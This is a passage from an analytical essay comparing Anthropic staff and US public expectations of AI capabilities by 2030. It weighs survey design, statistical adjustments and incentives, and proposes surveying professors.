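LEAP could begin this work, because it surveys the same people repeatedly and records their employers. But with 41 professors on the panel, only a handful are likely to move to a lab in any year. A dedicated study could instead recruit doctoral students near the end of their degrees, when many are about to choose between academia and a lab.

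### Agreement about today, disagreement about 2030

Anthropic's poll was part of a comparison between its staff and the American public. It separates what people know about AI now from what they project better than most studies do. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees from all departments between 9 and 12 August. Later that month, the polling company Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults. According to Park's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It asked when AI would be technically able to do each as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone used it that way.

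The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, but their expectations for 2030 were far apart.

| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| AI able to do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% |

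The first row includes all adults, the next two cover adults with jobs, and the last covers only those who use AI at work.

Lab staff did not rate today's AI more highly than academics did. Their ratings should have been higher if they forecast earlier dates mainly because they knew of abilities the public had not heard about. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mostly about how to project progress from the present to 2030. That supports an explanation based on method, though staff could also have private information about the speed of progress.

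The last row of the table is also evidence that the disagreement isn't only about projection, because it concerns what AI does for people at work now. Sacher and colleagues calculated the economic growth in 2030 implied by each person's answers, and the median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to that difference. Staff may have better tools and more practice, or their work may suit AI better. Whatever the cause, two people can agree on what AI can do and still have very different experiences of how much it helps.

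Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. The study's interpretation is that the groups have similar theories of the labour market but different experiences of AI.

The 52-point difference on Nobel-level discoveries probably overstates how far apart the underlying beliefs are. Someone who sees a 55% chance of such discoveries and someone who sees a 99% chance can both say they expect them. Suppose people say so whenever they think the discoveries more likely than not, and the probabilities in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An average probability of about 70% among staff and 46% among the public would then produce the reported 91% and 39% who expect them. The averages would differ by 24 points, less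 than half the reported difference.

Some features of the design have the opposite effect. Adults could answer "don't know", and the analysis excluded the 12% to 21% who did so, depending on the question. Staff could only skip a question. If the same range applies to the question about Nobel-level discoveries, between 31% and 34% of all adults asked expected one by 2030. The reported share was 39%, which rose to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September.

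Incentives could have affected the staff answers too, since their employer ran the poll while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's investor roadshow began on 10 November, 25 days after the results came out, according to its *Announcements* page. The study states repeatedly that staff answers are not company plans or official forecasts.

These results don't measure the timing gap, because Anthropic's survey did not sample academics, and the public is a poor substitute for them. In LEAP, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts also gave AI a 32% chance of mattering at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, while the public gave it 22%. Computer scientists would therefore probably fall between the two groups in Anthropic's survey.

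Asking professors about the same eight tasks would be cheap and informative. If they agreed with lab staff about what AI can do now but still gave much later dates, the gap would more likely come from differences in forecasting method, incentives or who joins a lab than from professors not knowing what AI can do. The survey would have to ask for probabilities rather than a single year or a yes-or-no answer. It should also include a task from AI research itself, because a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry could come long before or long after a laboratory that runs without people.
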